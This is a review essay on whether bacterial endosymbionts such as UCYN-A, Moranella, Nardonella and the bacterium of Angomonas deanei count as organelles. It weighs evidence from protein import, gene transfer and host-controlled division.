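In March 2024 Zehr and his colleagues reported in *Cell* that UCYN-A's size is roughly proportional to its host's across species of the alga (ASM, *Beyond Endosymbiosis*, 2024). Mitochondria and chloroplasts also scale with their cells. The researchers reproduced the pattern with a model in which the exchange of nutrients controls how fast both partners grow. The scaling is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond metabolic integration, because two organisms that feed each other could grow in proportion without exchanging any proteins. At that stage the team called UCYN-A only "organelle-like".

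A month later, Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024) argued in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* that UCYN-A is an organelle. They studied the alga's division with soft X-ray tomography, which combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional picture of the cell's interior. UCYN-A replicated and divided in close coordination with the alga's other organelles, and the daughter cells inherited it. The Advanced Light Source, the X-ray facility in Berkeley where the team took the images, interprets this as host control over UCYN-A's division. Coordinated division alone would not have been enough to reclassify UCYN-A as an organelle, since the bacterium in *Angomonas deanei* also divides in step with its host.

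Coale and colleagues then looked for imported proteins by isolating UCYN-A from the algae and comparing the amount of each protein in it with the amount in whole algal cells. A contaminating host protein should be scarcer in the isolated sample than in the whole cell, but more than 350 proteins encoded by the alga's genome were more abundant in the isolated UCYN-A.

This comparison does not show exactly where the proteins were, because a protein attached to the outside of UCYN-A would also be more abundant in the sample. Two further findings make import much more likely. First, about 62% of these proteins have a targeting signal, a similar extra stretch at the tail end. The mass spectrometer detected no fragments of that stretch, which suggests that the cell cuts it off on import. Second, many of the proteins complete pathways for which UCYN-A has only some of the genes. ASM mentions enzymes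 that make certain amino acids and nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

The enzyme methionyl-tRNA formyltransferase is better evidence of dependence. Bacteria start their proteins with a chemically modified amino acid, and this enzyme modifies it after it is attached to a carrier RNA. UCYN-A has lost the gene for the enzyme and imports a version made by the alga. A host could supply a missing amino acid as a small molecule, but this reaction takes place on UCYN-A's own carrier RNA, so the enzyme has to be inside UCYN-A. UCYN-A therefore probably meets Nowack's criterion, though the evidence is indirect, as it is for the DNA polymerase that the chromatophore imports.

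It is less clear how much of UCYN-A's protein comes from the alga. The Advanced Light Source says that the alga makes around half of the proteins UCYN-A needs, but 350 imported proteins would be less than a quarter of the total if UCYN-A used all 1,188 of its own genes. The gap could arise because UCYN-A makes relatively few of its own proteins at any one time, or because the survey missed many imports. This share matters for ASM's version of the import criterion, which requires the host's genes to encode most of an organelle's proteins. Mitochondria easily meet that criterion, but the chromatophore does not, and the nitroplast may not either.

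The import signal is at the protein's tail, which the ribosome builds last. Sørensen and colleagues therefore infer that the protein, unlike most mitochondrial proteins, leaves the ribosome fully folded before anything recognises it as cargo for UCYN-A. Nobody knows how the proteins cross the membranes, or how the 38% without the tail signal reach UCYN-A.

### Import without gene transfer

Protein import does not depend on gene transfer, because the import machinery recognises a signal on the protein, wherever its gene came from. The two are easy to confuse because mitochondria and chloroplasts have both.

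The host's own genes are an obvious source of proteins to import. The alga already had to make amino acids and nucleotides for itself. It probably also had a formyltransferase before UCYN-A arrived, since mitochondria and chloroplasts start their proteins the way bacteria do. If a mutation added the tail signal to a spare copy of one of these genes, the alga's enzyme would reach UCYN-A and do the same work as UCYN-A's own, whose gene could then decay without harm. This is the ratchet that moves genes into the nucleus, except that here the endosymbiont's gene disappears without a copy ever entering the nucleus.

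Sørensen and colleagues find that the host's own genes usually make up for most of the functions an inherited endosymbiont has lost. Some of these genes previously served the host's older organelles. Genes from unrelated bacteria are the next most common source, and genes from the endosymbiont itself are the least common.

Suzuki and colleagues found genes in the alga that may have come from bacteria other than UCYN-A. They searched for messenger RNAs that resembled cyanobacterial genes and found 215 candidates. Phylogenetic trees supported nine of these, which encode three kinds of enzyme. UCYN-A has none of these genes, and the trees group them with genes from other cyanobacteria, so the alga probably acquired them by horizontal gene transfer. Two of the enzymes process peptidoglycan, which bacteria must cut and rebuild as they grow and divide, so they might help the alga maintain UCYN-A.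 But Suzuki and colleagues did not show where in the cell the enzymes work, and they could not tell whether the genes arrived before or after UCYN-A.

Gene transfer may still matter. *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis*, a review, notes a proposal that massive gene transfer drives the host's growing control over its endosymbiont. Transferred genes are also hard to return, so they could make a partnership permanent. But a host can exert control through its own proteins, and UCYN-A's loss of its formyltransferase gene is as permanent as a transfer to the nucleus would have been.

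Under the 1985 criterion as Gruber reports it, finding a single transferred gene whose protein returns to UCYN-A would reclassify UCYN-A from an endosymbiont to an organelle, although nothing about how it works would have changed. Gene transfer is better treated as evidence about a partnership's history. It can also suggest protein import before anyone has demonstrated it, as it did for the chromatophore.

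### How firm the absence of transfer is

Suzuki and colleagues searched the alga's RNA because they did not have its nuclear genome. Their RNA sequences contained complete copies of 81.5% of a standard set of genes that almost all eukaryotes have, and fragments of another 5.9%. About one in eight was missing, so the data could lack a few transferred genes. The RNA also came from cells that had lost UCYN-A, and these cells might have switched off genes that serve only UCYN-A.

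That second worry is probably minor. Sørensen and colleagues print a dozen examples of the tail signal, and the labels on those sequences match the RNA data from the same strain. The alga apparently kept transcribing genes for proteins destined for a nitroplast it no longer had. Coale and colleagues also found no transferred genes, so any that remain undiscovered are probably few.

One possible reason for the lack of transfer is that the alga has only one UCYN-A. DNA can reach the nucleus when an endosymbiont breaks open, but a cell that loses its only UCYN-A this way has none left to pass on. *Epithemia*, a group of diatoms, has two to 16 related nitrogen-fixing bodies per cell. *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* reports broken and rearranged pieces of their DNA in the nucleus of one species, though none of the pieces works as a gene, and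 no transferred DNA in another species. These results fit the explanation only loosely. *Angomonas deanei* also has a nuclear gene that apparently came from its bacterium, even though it has only one bacterium per cell.

### An alga that can lose its nitroplast

The main evidence against calling UCYN-A a full organelle is that the alga can live without it. Suzuki and colleagues describe three strains from the coasts of Japan. One had UCYN-A when they isolated it, lost it early in cultivation and went on growing. Another had no UCYN-A when they first examined it, and they could not tell whether it had lost UCYN-A in the laboratory or never had it. The third kept its UCYN-A for about a year, until the strain died out. The researchers suspect that losing UCYN-A is fairly rare.

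Sørensen and colleagues write that the alga can lose UCYN-A when it gets nitrogen compounds from outside. But Suzuki and colleagues isolated the cells in a medium without added nitrogen compounds, and the cells without UCYN-A later grew both with and without nitrate. These cells probably couldn't use nitrate directly, because the researchers found no RNA for the proteins that take it up and convert it. The alga makes plenty of ammonia transporters, but the medium contained no ammonia.

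Suzuki and colleagues think the ammonia came from other bacteria in the cultures. One was a relative of *Mesorhizobium*, a genus that includes nitrogen-fixing partners of plants. The alga may have absorbed the ammonia from the water or eaten the bacteria. If so, it still depended on bacteria for nitrogen after it lost UCYN-A.

The loss matters more for some definitions than for others. Nowack's criterion is whether the endosymbiont can survive without the host's proteins, so it doesn't matter whether the host can survive without the endosymbiont. Gruber requires each partner to need the other, and the strain that lost UCYN-A survives without it, though only in the laboratory. The problem for Gruber's criterion would be more serious if the strain that had no UCYN-A from the start had also lacked it in the sea. The original description of this stage of the alga's life cycle does not mention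 a body like UCYN-A, but one may have been overlooked.

An organelle can be dispensable. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* lost their mitochondria, but they already had bacterial genes that could take over an essential job of the mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides* inherited those genes, so it can live without mitochondria wherever it goes. The alga has no known genes that could do the same for UCYN-A, and it would probably starve without UCYN-A in nitrogen-poor water.

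*Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that lost its plastid, is a closer parallel because it gets from its host what the plastid used to make, much as the alga gets ammonia from the bacteria around it. Neither example shows that an organelle can disappear as quickly as UCYN-A did in that one strain. Researchers would need to know how often the alga lives without UCYN-A in the sea to judge how much the loss matters. If such algae were common and reproduced for many generations, the two partners would not form a single lineage in Gruber's sense, however many proteins UCYN-A imported.

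### How biologists have received the claim

In 2021 Suzuki and colleagues, who had found no sign of gene transfer, speculated that UCYN-A might be at an early stage, before becoming an organelle. A survey of imported proteins, published in 2024, persuaded many others that it is an organelle. Oliver Caspari, a molecular biologist at the University of Bonn who was not involved, told Buehler of *Science News* that protein import was "really the smoking gun". Massana also accepts that UCYN-A has become an organelle in *The nitroplast*, a commentary published alongside the study, and *Living together*, a 2026 review, calls it a "bona fide organelle".

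Other papers are more cautious about calling the nitroplast an organelle. The review of the *Azolla* symbiosis calls it an "organelle-like structure", and *Comparative Genomics Insights Into the Evolutionary Disparities* treats organelle status as a possibility. Coale and colleagues themselves describe an organelle at an "early evolutionary stage". According to *Diel remodeling and cellular integration of the nitroplast*, a 2026 preprint, it is still unclear how the alga integrates and regulates the nitroplast.

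Researchers have proposed up to eight lineages of UCYN-A, and *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* notes that the evidence for a nitroplast comes from only one of them, UCYN-A2. Its best-known relative, UCYN-A1, lives in a smaller alga of the open ocean. The two share about 96% of their genes and lack the same major pathways, so UCYN-A1 may well import proteins too. But their DNA sequences are less than 85% identical on average, and a missing pathway does not prove that the host supplies the enzymes. Suzuki and colleagues suspected that UCYN-A1 might be the more permanent partner, because UCYN-A2 could disappear where ammonia is plentiful.

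## Imported proteins in symbionts that few call organelles

The chromatophore and the nitroplast each import hundreds of host proteins. Researchers have also reported host-made proteins inside bacteria that few people call organelles, which live in aphids, mealybugs, weevils and the roots of legumes. These reports make protein import harder to use as a dividing line between organelles and endosymbionts. The evidence that the proteins get inside the bacteria, and that the bacteria need them, varies from case to case.

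Most of the insect evidence comes from labelling host proteins with antibodies, each made to bind to one protein, the same method that located PsaE in *Paulinella*. This method detects only proteins that researchers choose to look for, and an antibody may also bind to a different protein with a similar structure.

### An aphid protein of unknown function

Pea aphids live on plant sap, which is short of several amino acids that animals cannot make. The bacterium *Buchnera* supplies them. It lives in specialised cells called bacteriocytes and has passed from mother to offspring for more than 100 million years. *Buchnera* cannot multiply outside these cells, and the aphid cannot reproduce without it.

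The aphid's nucleus has no working gene from *Buchnera*, but Sørensen and colleagues count 12 genes that apparently came from other bacteria, seven of them highly active in the bacteriocytes. In *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer*, Nikoh and Nakabachi (2009) confirmed that two bacterial-looking sequences from these cells are part of the aphid's genome and not contamination. One of the 12 genes encodes the protein RlpA4.

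Toyohashi University of Technology's *世界初、動物とバクテリアの融合機構の一端を解明* (2014), a press release in Japanese, describes how Atsushi Nakabachi's team located RlpA4. They made the protein in *E. coli*, purified it and used it to produce antibodies. The antibodies detected RlpA4 in the mother aphid's bacteriocytes but not in her head, gut or the embryos inside her. Within the bacteriocytes, the signal overlapped the *Buchnera* cells, and gold labelling under an electron microscope showed RlpA4 inside those cells. A weaker signal near the membranes around *Buchnera* may come from RlpA4 that is entering the cells.

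Several methods therefore indicate that RlpA4 enters *Buchnera*, though all of them used the same antibodies. Nobody knows what the protein does there. It begins with a signal peptide, which directs it into the secretory pathway. That pathway probably takes it across the host membrane that surrounds *Buchnera*, but how it crosses the bacterium's own two membranes is unclear.

The antibodies detected no RlpA4 in the bacteriocytes of embryos, although these cells already contain *Buchnera*. Unless the amount was too small to detect, *Buchnera* can live without the protein for a time, which would count against dependence in Nowack's sense.

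Other candidates include 11 proteins that have a signal peptide but no known relatives, encoded by genes among the 50 whose activity is most concentrated in the bacteriocytes. Seven of the 11 are short, cysteine-rich peptides, and four of these harm *E. coli* when researchers add them from outside. Sørensen and colleagues think some of these proteins probably enter *Buchnera*, but no one has demonstrated this yet.

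### A cell wall that insect and bacterium build together

The mealybug *Planococcus citri* has two bacterial symbionts, one living inside the other. The outer one, *Tremblaya*, has about 120 protein-coding genes, and the inner one, *Moranella*, has about 400. *Moranella* has only some of the genes for making a peptidoglycan wall, and *Tremblaya* has none. Several of the missing genes are in the insect's nuclear genome, which acquired them from other bacteria. This was surprising because animals do not make peptidoglycan and their immune systems react strongly to it.

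A gene in the nucleus does not show that the pathway works. Thale cress has kept some peptidoglycan genes, for example, but its chloroplasts have no peptidoglycan, and at least one of the enzymes has taken on a different job. Bublitz, Chadwick and colleagues (2019), in *Peptidoglycan Production by an Insect-Bacterial Mosaic*, therefore tested the mealybug's pathway directly:

1. They searched about 1,500 pooled mealybugs for the building blocks of peptidoglycan with mass spectrometry and found them. Only about 0.6% of the bacterial gene sequences in comparable insects came from bacteria other than *Tremblaya* and *Moranella*, so contamination is an unlikely source.
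2. They fed mealybugs on potatoes containing D-alanine labelled with heavy nitrogen. D-alanine is the mirror image of the alanine in proteins, and bacteria build it into peptidoglycan. After a week the label formed rings around the *Moranella* cells but not around *Tremblaya*. Ordinary alanine, the control, spread evenly through the tissue.
3. They gave mealybugs cefsulodin, an antibiotic that blocks a late step in wall construction. The gap between *Moranella*'s two membranes widened from 11.5 to 26.1 nanometres, while the spacing of *Tremblaya*'s membranes did not change significantly.
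4. They produced an antibody against MurF, an enzyme that helps to make the building blocks and whose gene exists only in the insect's nucleus. It bound throughout the interior of *Moranella* and in parts of the insect tissue, but not in *Tremblaya*.

The first three steps show that *Moranella* has a wall, and the fourth is the evidence for import. Insect ribosomes make proteins outside *Tremblaya*, so MurF would have to cross *Tremblaya*'s three membranes and then *Moranella*'s two. Its signal peptide probably takes it across the outermost membrane, which comes from the host, but nobody knows how it crosses the other four.

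Bublitz and colleagues point out that the messenger RNA for MurF might enter instead of the protein, which *Moranella*'s own ribosomes would then build. Sørensen and colleagues think RNA import is very unlikely in general, because the targeting signals of imported proteins are conserved as amino acid sequences and because experiments in legumes and *Paulinella* suggest that proteins are imported. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence comes from other partnerships. Bublitz and colleagues did not run an inhibitor experiment like the one Nowack and Grossman ran for PsaE.

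Most of the wall genes in the insect's nucleus encode enzymes for the early steps, inside the bacterial cell, while *Moranella* has kept genes for steps at or beyond its inner membrane. Bublitz and colleagues speculate that the import route can carry soluble proteins but not membrane proteins. They also suggest that making the building blocks inside *Moranella* hides them from the insect's immune system.

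They located only MurF among these enzymes, so import of the others is an inference. Sørensen and colleagues think a general import route probably exists, since a mealybug that can move one protein across five membranes can probably move others.

### Weevils

Weevils need a lot of the amino acid tyrosine to make their thick, hard cuticles. Many weevils get it from *Nardonella*, a bacterium with only about 200 genes that has lost almost every metabolic pathway except the one for tyrosine. Even that pathway lacks its last enzyme, an aminotransferase.

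In *Host-Encoded Aminotransferase Import into the Endosymbiotic Bacteria Nardonella of Red Palm Weevil*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found five aminotransferase genes in the weevil's genome, two of which are more active in the bacteriocytes. Using RNA interference, which reduces the output of a chosen gene, they showed that the weevil needs the enzymes from both of these genes to produce tyrosine, as earlier work had shown for their counterparts in another weevil. They then used antibodies to locate both enzymes inside *Nardonella*. Neither enzyme has a signal peptide, which fits with *Nardonella* having no host membrane around it.

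RNA interference does not show where the enzymes work, because it reduces them everywhere. The weevil could instead carry out the last step in its own cytoplasm if the tyrosine precursor leaked out of *Nardonella*. The antibodies are therefore the only evidence of import, and Sørensen and colleagues want further experiments to confirm it.

In cereal weevils of the genus *Sitophilus*, the bacterium *Sodalis pierantonius* replaced *Nardonella* about 20 million years ago. Its genome is decaying but still large, at 4.51 million base pairs. The weevil's bacteriocytes make plenty of ColA, a small antimicrobial peptide, and antibodies detect it inside the bacterium. RNA interference experiments indicate that ColA helps control the bacterium's growth and keep it inside the bacteriocytes. *E. coli* cells exposed to ColA swell and accumulate extra copies of their genome, as *Sodalis* does in the weevil.

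ColA probably enters the bacterium by binding to proteins in its outer membrane. The ColA antibodies also bind to *Nardonella* from palm weevils, which suggests that weevils were using the peptide before they acquired *Sodalis*. If so, a host can use an old defence on a new bacterium without evolving a new import system. This supports the order Nowack proposed, in which proteins that control the endosymbiont come first.

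### Legumes and their nitrogen-fixing bacteria

Legumes send far more proteins into their bacteria than any of these insects is known to. The bacteria, called rhizobia, live in swellings on the roots, where they fix nitrogen. *Medicago truncatula*, a small relative of alfalfa, has about 700 genes for peptides that it makes almost only in these swellings. Most of the peptides are 35 to 55 amino acids long once the plant has removed the signal peptide.

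The peptides travel through the plant's secretory pathway to the compartments that house the bacteria. Some act on the bacterial membrane and others inside the bacteria. The peptides stop the bacteria from dividing, enlarge them, increase the number of genome copies in each and change which genes they use. Bacteria changed in this way cannot reproduce. In legumes without such peptides, the bacteria keep their normal size and ability to reproduce.

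There is good evidence that the peptides cause the change. Plants with a defect in the enzyme complex that removes the signal peptide cannot deliver their proteins to the bacteria, and the bacteria do not differentiate. Deleting a single peptide can severely disrupt the process, and adding some of the peptides to free-living rhizobia in culture causes part of the same change.

Rhizobia also help import the peptides, probably through a transporter called BacA that carries them across the inner membrane. Bacteria that lack BacA quickly burst in plants that make the peptides. The peptides damage membranes, so moving them inside limits the harm.

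Rhizobia do not enter the seeds, so each seedling starts without them and picks up its own from the soil.

### Effectors and replacements

If any protein import were enough to make a symbiont an organelle, rhizobia would be organelles. Sørensen and colleagues avoid this conclusion by distinguishing effector proteins from proteins that replace lost functions. The table applies this distinction to each case.

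| Host protein | Bacterium | Size in kilodaltons | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides of *Medicago* | rhizobia | mostly about 4–6 | effectors |
| ColA of cereal weevils | *Sodalis* | 8.6 | effector |
| RlpA4 of the pea aphid | *Buchnera* | 21.2 | unknown |
| Two aminotransferases of the palm weevil | *Nardonella* | 45.8 and 48.3 | replacement |
| MurF of the mealybug | *Moranella* | 56 | replacement |

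The distinction follows from the gene transfer ratchet, a main reason import matters, and is not an exception made just to exclude rhizobia. A peptide that only enlarges a bacterium or stops it dividing makes none of the bacterium's genes redundant, so the ratchet cannot start.

The known effectors are also much smaller than the replacement enzymes. A bacterial transporter like BacA can take in a short peptide, so importing one may require little new machinery, whereas a 56-kilodalton enzyme needs some other route. But size is only a rough guide to a protein's role, since the chromatophore's PsaE is smaller than ColA and is a working part of photosystem I.

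The import criterion works for legumes, but the mealybug is a harder case. *Moranella* passes from mother to offspring, helps to make amino acids the insect needs, and appears to import an enzyme that neither it nor *Tremblaya* can make. If *Moranella* cannot survive without its wall, it is an organelle by Nowack's criterion. It would then be an organelle inside an endosymbiont, because *Tremblaya*, which has less than a third as many genes, would remain an endosymbiont until someone found an imported protein it needed.

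Some related mealybugs have the same nested arrangement but lack these wall genes in their nucleus, so the import criterion could classify two very similar partnerships differently. ASM's version of the criterion requires host genes to encode most of an organelle's proteins. That would probably exclude *Moranella*, but it excludes the chromatophore too. Defenders of the import criterion do better to accept that *Moranella* may be an organelle, even though that sounds odd.

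*Nardonella* is a less clear case, because an imported protein can replace a lost function without the endosymbiont depending on it. The aminotransferases complete a tyrosine pathway that *Nardonella* can no longer finish, but *Nardonella* could in principle absorb tyrosine, a small molecule, from its host. The weevil clearly depends on them, but nobody has shown that *Nardonella* would die if the enzymes stayed outside it.

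### What the surveys could have missed

These cases matter more because researchers have rarely ruled out protein import in other insect endosymbionts. The best-known negative result is from *Large-Scale Label-Free Quantitative Proteomics of the Pea aphid-Buchnera Symbiosis* (Poliakov, Russell and colleagues, 2011), which compared the amounts of individual proteins in *Buchnera* and in the aphid's cells and found no evidence that either partner selectively transfers proteins to the other.

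The survey detected 1,940 of the 34,616 proteins predicted from the aphid's genome, or 5.6%. As a rough guide, if each imported protein had the same 5.6% chance of detection, the chance of missing all *n* of them would be 0.944ⁿ, which is 56% for ten proteins and 0.3% for a hundred. The real chance of detection is probably higher for many proteins, because the 34,616 include some that bacteriocytes do not make. It is lower for short peptides, which yield few measurable fragments.

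The survey is therefore good evidence against the import of hundreds of proteins but weak evidence against the import of a few. Nakabachi's team found RlpA4 in *Buchnera* three years later, which supports this reading. *Buchnera* also secretes a protein that it needs to pass to the next generation, according to *A secreted endosymbiont protein essential for colonizing host cells*, a 2025 preprint.

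The results are similar for *Epithemia*, the diatom with nitrogen-fixing bodies. A survey found only six host proteins concentrated in these bodies, but it detected just 6.5% of the proteins predicted from the nuclear genome, so it may have missed others. Sørensen and colleagues still think the bodies import fewer proteins than the chromatophore and the nitroplast do, because surveys of those two found hundreds of imports while detecting a similar share of the endosymbiont's own proteins.

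Genomes suggest that some protein import has gone unnoticed. Endosymbionts with genomes smaller than 200,000 base pairs often cannot make their own membrane lipids or insert proteins into their membranes, so the host must supply the lipids and presumably some of the proteins. In many species the endosymbiont has also lost genes for copying DNA or making proteins, and Sørensen and colleagues note that some of the host's counterparts of these genes are especially active in the bacteriocytes. They call it an oversimplification to assume that such bacteria exchange only small molecules with their hosts. But inferring import from missing genes can be a mistake, as it was with the chromatophore's missing carriers, and in most species nobody has tested whether the host's proteins get in.

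### Experiments that would settle it

The obvious next step is to survey insect endosymbionts of different ages and genome sizes as completely as Coale and colleagues surveyed the nitroplast. In the mealybug, a survey of isolated *Moranella* could show whether it also contains the other wall enzymes encoded by the insect. Blocking insect and bacterial ribosomes separately would show which of them make MurF.

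To test dependence, researchers would have to reduce a host protein and measure the effect on the bacterium rather than on the host. RNA interference already works in weevils. If *Nardonella* declined when the weevil made less aminotransferase, researchers could then feed the weevil extra tyrosine. A recovery would suggest that *Nardonella* needs only the tyrosine, while a continued decline would suggest that it needs the enzyme itself. In mealybugs, reducing MurF would show whether *Moranella* can multiply without a cell wall, and *Tremblaya*, which has no wall, would be a control for general harm to the insect.

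This kind of test is most needed for RlpA4, because researchers have used antibodies to find where the protein goes but have not learned from its sequence what it does. If *Buchnera* kept multiplying normally without RlpA4, the protein would probably be an effector or have no important role. If *Buchnera* stopped multiplying, researchers would still have to find out whether RlpA4 replaces something *Buchnera* has lost or controls the bacterium's growth.

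## Host control of division and inheritance

*Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled relative of the sleeping sickness parasite, carries one bacterium that divides in step with it. Researchers have shown that this bacterium stops multiplying when they remove host proteins that help it divide. None of the insect studies shows that a bacterium depends on its host's proteins in this way. The *Angomonas* results suggest another possible criterion, that an endosymbiont becomes an organelle when it can no longer reproduce without its host's proteins, whether or not any of them enter it.

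### Synchrony, vertical transmission and host-driven division

"Host control of reproduction" can refer to several things. Synchrony means that the endosymbiont divides at a fixed point in the host's cell cycle, the sequence of steps by which a cell grows and splits. Vertical transmission, the passing of endosymbionts from parent to offspring, does not require such timing. In host-driven division, host proteins trigger or carry out the endosymbiont's division.

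Inheritance, division by host proteins, and division in step with the host cell often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Many insect endosymbionts pass from mother to offspring without dividing in step with the host's cells. Human mitochondria pass to daughter cells, and host proteins pinch them in two, but they divide throughout the cell's life. Some legumes stop their root bacteria from dividing at all, but do not pass the bacteria on to their seedlings. A criterion based on control therefore has to require both that the endosymbiont is inherited and that it needs host proteins to divide.

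How much control a host needs depends partly on how many endosymbionts it has. If a dividing cell contains *n* endosymbionts and each goes to either daughter cell at random, the chance that one daughter gets none is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 50% for two endosymbionts, 12.5% for four and 0.003% for sixteen. A host that normally has one endosymbiont has two when it divides, so half of all divisions would produce a daughter without one unless something placed one on each side. A host with many endosymbionts could rely on random distribution.

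*Novymonas esmeraldas*, a more distant relative of *Angomonas*, independently acquired a different bacterium and houses many in each cell. Maurya (2025), in *Unraveling host-derived molecular mechanisms for interacting with a bacterial endosymbiont*, takes their number as a sign that host and bacterium do not divide in step. The bacterium's genome has also shrunk less than that of the *Angomonas* endosymbiont, which suggests that the partnership is younger.

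### How the bacterium in Angomonas divides

The ancestor of *Angomonas* and two related genera acquired its bacterium 40 to 120 million years ago. The bacterium lies free in the cytoplasm and supplies the host with haem, vitamins and several amino acids. Its genome has shrunk to about 0.8 million base pairs. The bacterium divides first, followed by the base of the flagellum, the kinetoplast (a mass of mitochondrial DNA), the nucleus and finally the cell itself.

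In 2023 Nowack's laboratory reported seven nucleus-encoded proteins that go to the bacterium, three of which gather at its division site. ETP9 is a dynamin-like protein, a type that forms rings around membranes and pinches them. ETP7 resembles enzymes that cut peptidoglycan. ETP2 resembles no known protein outside this group of hosts.

The bacterium needs help because it has lost most of its own division genes. Maurya, Kröninger and colleagues (2025), in *A nucleus-encoded dynamin-like protein controls endosymbiont division in the trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, compared genomes across all three genera and concluded that none of the bacteria can build a dividing wall alone. They have kept the gene for FtsZ, the protein that starts division in most bacteria. Maurya, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9*, added the role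 of ETP2. Together, the two studies give this sequence:

1. The bacterium's own FtsZ forms a ring against the inside of its inner membrane, at the middle of the cell.
2. ETP2 gathers at the same place at about the same time. The images do not show clearly which of the two arrives first.
3. ETP9 arrives after FtsZ and forms a ring around the bacterium. It normally needs ETP2 to find the place.
4. The bacterium narrows at the ring and splits.

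Mitochondria and chloroplasts also divide with the help of dynamin-like proteins on their outer surface. ETP9 probably arose when the host duplicated and adapted the gene for one of these proteins, which helps divide its mitochondria. ETP5, another of the seven proteins, may have needed even less change. It occurs throughout the family that includes the sleeping sickness parasite. Maurya found that the versions from that parasite and from *Leishmania*, neither of which has a bacterium, also go to the bacterium when *Angomonas* makes them.

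The number of host proteins known or suspected at the bacterium has grown, but not to hundreds. Hammond, Chmelová and colleagues (2026), in *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, detected 65% of the bacterium's predicted proteins and 51% of the host's, far better coverage than the aphid survey. They placed 11 nucleus-encoded proteins at the bacterium: four of the original seven, one new protein confirmed with a fluorescent tag, and six not yet confirmed. The other three of the original seven bring the total to 14.

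The survey detected ETP9 but did not place it at the bacterium, probably because it attaches only briefly, late in division. A survey of a mixed population of cells can therefore overlook proteins that matter for division.

### What happens without the host's proteins

Maurya and colleagues tried to delete both copies of the ETP9 gene in a strain that cannot live without its bacterium, and every attempt failed. A strain that had already lost its bacterium could live without the gene. They then reduced the protein with morpholinos, short synthetic strands that bind to a gene's messenger RNA and keep ribosomes from translating it. The bacteria grew into long filaments without splitting, and the host cells became distorted. FtsZ rings still formed along the filaments, so the bacteria could begin to divide but not finish.

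Failed deletions are weak evidence on their own because a deletion can fail for technical reasons. The morpholino results and the strain without bacteria make the case much stronger. That strain is an imperfect control, though, because it comes from a different parent strain.

ETP2 is less essential. Maurya and colleagues obtained a single mutant line with both copies of its gene disrupted, and it grew more slowly than normal cells. Of 425 mutant cells, 32% were distorted and contained filamentous bacteria, 20% had no bacterium, and 3% were almost separate but still joined by an undivided bacterium. The remaining 45% looked normal. ETP9 may therefore sometimes reach its correct location without ETP2, or the fragment of ETP2 that the mutant still makes may be enough to direct it there.

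The evidence on the other proteins is weaker. Maurya reduced ETP7 with two morpholinos, but only one produced filaments, and only in some cells. Cells with fewer copies of the ETP5 gene grew slowly, and a few contained chains of undivided bacteria.

The ETP9 experiments are the most direct evidence of dependence for any of the partnerships whose status is disputed. For the chromatophore and the nitroplast, biologists still infer dependence from missing genes. But Nowack's criterion applies to *imported* proteins, and ETP9 apparently works from the cytoplasm without entering the bacterium. ETP7 would have to cross at least the outer membrane to reach the peptidoglycan, and microscope images suggest that two more host proteins, ETP3 and ETP8, enter the bacterium. Nobody has shown that the bacterium needs any of these three.

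### Which partner sets the pace

Synchronized division alone does not show that the host controls the bacterium, because at least three arrangements would look the same under a microscope. The host might trigger the bacterium's division, or the host might be unable to divide until the bacterium has. Both might also grow at the rate their shared food supply allows, without signaling each other.

Blocking division in one partner and watching the other can show why the two divide in step. If the bacterium's division depends on the host's, blocking the host's division should also stop the bacterium's. The reverse should hold if the host depends on the bacterium. If they merely share a food supply, each should keep dividing for a while when the other is blocked.

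Maurya and colleagues blocked host division by reducing alpha-tubulin, a protein in the cell's internal skeleton. The bacteria piled up in clumps inside the misshapen hosts but appeared fully divided, so the bacterium can divide before its host finishes dividing.

Blocking the bacterium's division had a much larger effect on the host. When ETP2 was scarce or missing, many hosts had several kinetoplasts and flagella but only one enlarged nucleus. They kept copying their DNA without dividing their nuclei. Hosts without bacteria kept their normal shape after the same treatment, so the damage came from the undivided bacterium, not from the loss of ETP2 itself.

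The host appears to depend on the bacterium's division more than the reverse, which is the opposite of what "host control" suggests. But an undivided bacterium may simply block the host cell from dividing. Good evidence for this comes from the cells still joined by a bacterium and from those that apparently finished dividing but left one daughter without one. A physical obstacle would explain these results at least as well as a signal from the bacterium.

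The experiments show that the host supplies essential parts of the division machinery, but not that it controls when division happens. FtsZ forms its rings without ETP2 or ETP9, probably at a site determined by the bacterium's own proteins, and ETP9 arrives only afterwards. The bacterium may therefore control where division happens, and perhaps when. Van Geelen-Kuenzel, Yurchenko and colleagues (2026), who studied *Angomonas deanei*, write only that the loss of the bacterium's division genes and the evolution of the host's proteins "appear" to make synchrony possible.

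A better test would be to make the host produce ETP2 and ETP9 earlier than normal in the cell cycle. The host's proteins would control the timing of division if the bacterium then divided early, but not if it still waited for FtsZ. The test requires genes that researchers can switch on at a chosen moment, and Nowack's laboratory has been developing such a system for *Angomonas*.

### The diatom Epithemia

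The nitrogen-fixing bodies of *Epithemia* are a useful comparison because they seem to be inherited reliably, though researchers have found little sign of host proteins at work. Sørensen and colleagues report that the diatom passes them on in asexual and sexual reproduction and keeps their number between 2 and 16 per cell. It is unclear whether the six host proteins concentrated in these bodies cross the bacterial membranes.

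*The genome sequences of the marine diatom Epithemia pelagica strain UHM3201* reports a genome of 2.48 million base pairs for the diatom's spheroid bodies. That is three times the size of the endosymbiont's genome in *Angomonas* and larger than the nitroplast's.

*Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* presents these diatoms as evidence for another route to an organelle, in which the endosymbiont would become a permanent, inherited part of the cell while still making nearly all its own proteins. Genetic integration would come late or not at all. The evidence is that the partnership has lasted with no working transferred gene and so few host proteins.

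However, an early stage of the usual route would look much the same. An endosymbiont with a large genome has lost fewer functions, so host proteins have less to replace. We cannot tell from living cells whether *Epithemia* will go on losing genes and importing proteins. The alternative route also leads to an organelle only under definitions that do not require import, so it can hardly count as evidence for those definitions.

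Researchers also do not know how the diatom limits the number of these bodies. Host proteins might divide them, but the host's sugar supply could also keep their number down. If the bodies were distributed between daughter cells at random, a cell with 16 would almost never produce a daughter without any, whereas a cell with only two would do so half the time.

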